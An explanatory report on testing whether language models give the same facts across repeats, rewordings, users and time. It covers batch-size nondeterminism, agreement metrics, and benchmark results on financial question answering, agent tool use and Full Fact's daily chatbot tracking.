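Two detectors are likely to miss the same errors when they rely on similar signals. Comparing a model's runs, for example, tends to miss errors that the model repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that these errors were also harder to detect using a signal from within a single run, so they would remain harder to catch even if the two signals were combined. The seven FinVerBench models that flagged everything are an extreme case of overlap, because running all of them would add nothing to running one.

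Wang tested splitting the review budget between answers that looked uncertain from the model's output and answers that the probe ranked as suspicious. With a budget of 20% of answers, this caught only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more of the errors than the probe alone, and the intervals for all three models included zero.

Detectors that use different evidence, such as a rule that reads XBRL tags and a judge that reads the text, are more likely to catch each other's misses. Two judges that receive the same wrong passage will probably make the same mistake. Before adding a detector, a team can run it on the errors the current system missed and on a sample of the correct claims that system passed. The first run gives the number of extra errors caught, and the second gives the number of extra false alarms.

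## Measuring whether answers stay the same

A model that answers a question correctly in a test may answer it differently when a user asks the next day. Factual stability is the degree to which a model gives the same facts when someone repeats a question, rewords it or asks it later. Four kinds of change can affect an answer.

| Change | What varies | Acme example |
|---|---|---|
| Between repeats | nothing that the user controls | the same prompt gives a 2025 gross margin of 40.0% once and 42.0% the next time |
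| Between wordings | the phrasing of the question | "What was gross margin?" gives 40.0%, but "What share of sales was gross profit?" gives 66.6% |
| Between users | the person's description, location, account or app | an investor gets revenue of $903 million and an employee gets $930 million |
| Over time | the model version or the sources it reads | 2024 revenue is $840 million in March and $825 million in October |

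Some changes in a model's answers are correct. If Acme revised its 2024 revenue in the summer, the October answer is right and the earlier figure of $840 million is out of date. The correct answer can also depend on who is asking. For example, prescriptions are free in Wales, while many patients in England pay for them.

Repeating a question word for word gives the baseline for the other three tests. If the answers state the same facts 86% of the time when the question is repeated and 85% when it is reworded, the wording has little effect, even though 15% of the answers to reworded questions changed.

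### Why identical settings can give different answers

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token. The same prompt should therefore always produce the same text, but on shared servers the text often varies.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that traced most of this variation to batch size. A provider's server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, many programs add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the total because computers round as they add.

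Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, so the differences are tiny. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

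The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different texts. It also wrote code that gives identical results for any batch size, so a provider can remove this cause of variation, though a customer who uses the model through an online service usually can't.

Retrieval can also add variation. If two passages are equally relevant, a search may return them in either order, which changes the prompt. Khatchadourian and Franco avoid this by sorting tied passages by their section of the filing and their position in it.

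Accuracy can change along with the text. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a study by Baldwin and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by up to 15% between runs, with gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes. A published score from one run may therefore be off by several points by chance, and a fair comparison of two models needs several runs of each.

### A procedure for testing stability

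1. Fix the questions. Each should name the company, measure and period, and have a dated reference answer and a tolerance.
2. Record the model version, settings, full prompt, retrieved passages and date, and whether the question went through an app or a programming interface.
3. Ask each question several times in separate conversations. Then change one thing at a time, such as the wording or the description of the user.
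4. Reduce each answer to its facts and compare those.
5. Report agreement beside accuracy, with the number of repeats.

The fourth step matters because text comparison can be wrong in both directions. A common measure is normalized edit distance:

distance = single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text

To measure whether answers stay the same, a program should compare the facts in each answer rather than its characters, as it would when checking a claim against a table. "Revenue was $903 million." and "Revenue was $930 million." differ by only two characters out of 25, a distance of 0.08, but their figures differ by $27 million. "Acme took in $903 million" is much further from the first sentence but gives the same figure.

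For facts, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of repeats that give the most common answer. This invented test asks four questions about Acme's income statement ten times each:

| Question | Answers | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $903 million (10) | 100% | 100% |
| Gross margin in 2025 | 42.0% (10) | 100% | 0% |
| Revenue growth in 2025 | 7.5% (7), 8.1% (3) | 70% | 70% |
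| Change in debt | "stable" (6), "not in the table" (4) | 60% | 40% |

The gross margin answer is the same every time and always wrong, so it would score as high as the revenue figure if agreement were the only measure. The two rows with middling agreement need different remedies, because a majority vote would correct the growth rate but give the wrong answer about debt.

Studies measure agreement in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answers. For the growth rate, 70% of the answers match the most common one, but only 53% of the possible pairs of answers match (24 of 45). The strictest measure, unanimity, requires all the answers to match, so this question fails it.

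Unanimity also falls as the number of repeats grows. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k independent repeats all agree is:

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

If a model gives the same answer to a question in 90% of independent runs, the chance that all repeats agree is about 73% for three repeats and 43% for eight. Unanimity scores are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of repeats.

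### How current models do on repeated questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the leading ones from late 2026. The benchmark has 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph or following a formatting rule. The tasks come in families of four, each with an original task and three variants that change the names, order of clauses or layout. Each model attempted every task six times at the provider's default settings.

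Kelly and colleagues score a task by the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all right. If c answers are right, this is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model with five right answers out of six has an accuracy of 83% on that task but scores only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying the scores of the four tasks in a family gives the chance that 16 answers are all right.

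| Model | One answer right | Four answers to one task right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Much of the drop from left to right comes from requiring more correct answers in a row. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right 85% of the time. The last column is still the relevant one for someone who plans to run a model thousands of times without checking each result.

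Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from tasks that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from tasks on which its answers varied.

Success on one version of a task was a poor predictor of success on the others. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the task families with any failures had them on only one of the four versions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three had 11 failures in total. A team that tests only one wording could therefore easily miss the one that causes failures.

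These variants differ in more than wording. Some change the correct answer, and one picture may be harder to read than another. To isolate the effect of wording, a test has to keep the facts and the expected answer the same.

More reasoning made some models much steadier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3% of families at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest setting, while Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. The effect also depended on the type of task. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A team that uses a model for calculations should therefore test stability at the effort setting it plans to use.

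The scores are a poor estimate of how stable answers about company accounts would be. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. On text-only families, the top nine models got all 16 answers right 83–97% of the time. Refusals also counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points.

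### Exact repetition in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, tested five older models on three financial tasks: answering questions about three banks' 10-Ks using retrieval, writing a client message with fixed fields, and turning a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows the share of outputs that were identical, character for character, at temperatures of 0 and 0.2.

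| Model | Retrieval: 0 | Retrieval: 0.2 | SQL: 0 | SQL: 0.2 | Message: 0 | Message: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

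Four of the five models repeated their SQL exactly, even with a little randomness. The same four models gave varying retrieval-based answers at a temperature of 0.2, and two of them did so even at zero. This is probably because an answer in ordinary prose can be worded in more ways than a short query can. The comparison doesn't show how often the facts changed, since a moved comma counts as a difference.

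Khatchadourian and Franco also define a measure of factual drift, which compares citations and numbers and allows numbers to differ by 5%. With that tolerance, revenue of $903 million and $930 million would count as the same fact, so company accounts need a much tighter limit.

The study's best-known result is the 12.5% repeatability (2 outputs out of 16) of GPT-OSS-120B, its largest model. The 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 36.0%. The model was clearly less repeatable than the small ones, but how much less is uncertain. The perfect scores are uncertain too, because 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%.

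Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that large models are inherently less repeatable and that banks should use models with seven or eight billion parameters for regulated work. Their comparison of five models can't establish this, because the models also differ in developer, design and the servers they ran on. Llama 3.3 70B was as repeatable as the small models on two of the three tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's SQL became more repeatable when the researchers added randomness, which should have made it less repeatable, although with 16 runs this could be chance.

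The advice also leaves out accuracy, which the study did not measure. Models with eight or nine billion parameters got 30–40% of the FinQA questions wrong in Wang's tests. A bank that chose one of them for its repeatability could get the same wrong figure every time it repeated a question.

### The same decision for different reasons

An agent is a model that calls tools, such as a database search, before it answers. Two runs of an agent can reach the same decision after looking at different evidence. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared the decisions and the tools used in 2,957 runs on invented cases. In one task, the agent had to escalate, dismiss or investigate a transaction alert. In the other, it had to fix, escalate or quarantine a faulty data record. The table shows the share of cases in which every run matched.

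| Agent and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data records | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

On the alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 always used the same tools and varied only their order or how often it called them, which may be harmless. On the data records, it used different tools in almost half the cases. On three alerts, GPT-OSS used the same sequence of tools every time but still reached different decisions.

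The result for GPT-OSS-20B also weakens the earlier conclusion about size. The model is a sixth as large as GPT-OSS-120B, yet its decisions varied on 14% of the alerts at temperature zero. Something about this model family, or how it was run in the tests, may affect consistency more than the number of parameters does.

Some of the agreement on decisions may be artificial. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's output, it filled in a default label, so two unreadable outputs would count as matching decisions. The records don't show which labels are defaults. A stability test should record an unreadable answer as a separate outcome.

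The workshop version of *Replayable Financial Agents* covers 74 model-task combinations and reports a correlation of 0.45 between repeatability and faithfulness to the evidence. The current version drops that correlation, along with one of the three tasks, whose totals and labels were inconsistent. It also explains that the original "faithfulness" score recorded only whether a decision matched the expected label, not whether the evidence supported that decision. The correlation therefore does not show that repeatable answers are better supported.

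The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the two tasks in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer but not the strongest models now available. Each model ran three times on each of 100 cases, and 190 of the 200 sets of runs had complete records. The figures are the average share of runs in a set that matched the set's most common result.

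| What the runs had in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The newer agents' decisions appear more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4's mostly because of how agreement was measured. Their scores of 95.1% and 94.2% count a case as two-thirds agreement when one of the three runs gives a different decision. If no case produced three different decisions, all three runs agreed in about 85% and 83% of cases, which is close to Claude Sonnet 4's 82% and 84%.

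Changing a tool's inputs can change what an agent learns. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in three runs and decided to escalate each time. In two runs, it found an entry that summarized 50 earlier cases, all with a recommendation to escalate. In the other run, it searched past fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, so it made the same decision without that evidence. The last row of the table overstates how often the evidence changed, because other differences, such as a reworded note to a colleague, also counted as mismatches.

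Incomplete records can hide changes. In a separate test with two small models, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, or every call, from the records of 48 runs that had matched perfectly. The edited records still matched perfectly, because the same calls were missing from all of them. Before trusting a high agreement score, a team should check that its records are complete, for example by comparing them with the database's log.

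### Asking the same questions every day

Company filings change a few times a year, but laws, prices and officeholders can change on any day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a 2026 benchmark that tracks such questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

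- factuality, meaning that claims are accurate and reflect the evidence
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limitations
- timeliness, meaning that the information is current or the chatbot warns that it may not be
- consistency over time and between wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change to a policy or figure. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Those answers could stay the same every day and still be wrong for a user in Scotland or Wales. Clear failures of consistency were less common. Full Fact found a handful, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent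 answer.

Asking a model the same question every day can catch errors that a single test would miss, but the answer can change either because the model was updated or because its answers vary at random. A model that never changes and answers correctly 80% of the time would be wrong on about 14 of 70 days, and its answer would switch between right and wrong about 22 times. A reader might mistake each switch for an update. Asking the question five times each day would help distinguish updates from random variation, because an update should shift most of the day's answers together.

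Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer "over time and when asked in different ways". Separate scores for consistency over time and across wordings would be more useful, since a company that wants steadier answers has to know whether its answers vary with the wording of the question or with updates. Timeliness also has to be measured alongside consistency, because a chatbot that never updates its answers would score well on consistency over time.

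An earlier trial by Full Fact tested whether answers change when the available sources do. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. All the models that had identified a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real gave the correct answer after the article appeared, but two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated picture of Earth as real.

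When comparing a model's answers before and after a fact check, it is important to compare every fact, because the model can fix one error and make another. Grok's first answer attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Its answer after the fact check omitted the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. An evaluator who compared only the disputed claim would have recorded a correction and missed the new error.

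Some of these corrections could be due to chance, since a model's answer may change even when its sources don't. The evidence is stronger where the chatbot cited the new article. Asking each question several times before and after publication would make the comparison more reliable.

The trial also shows why testers should record how they accessed a model. Full Fact accessed the models through programming interfaces, and OpenAI objected that this was not the usual ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them later. Google's test changed the model, the app and the date at once, so we can't tell which change made the difference. But it suggests that two people who ask "Gemini" the same question may get different facts.
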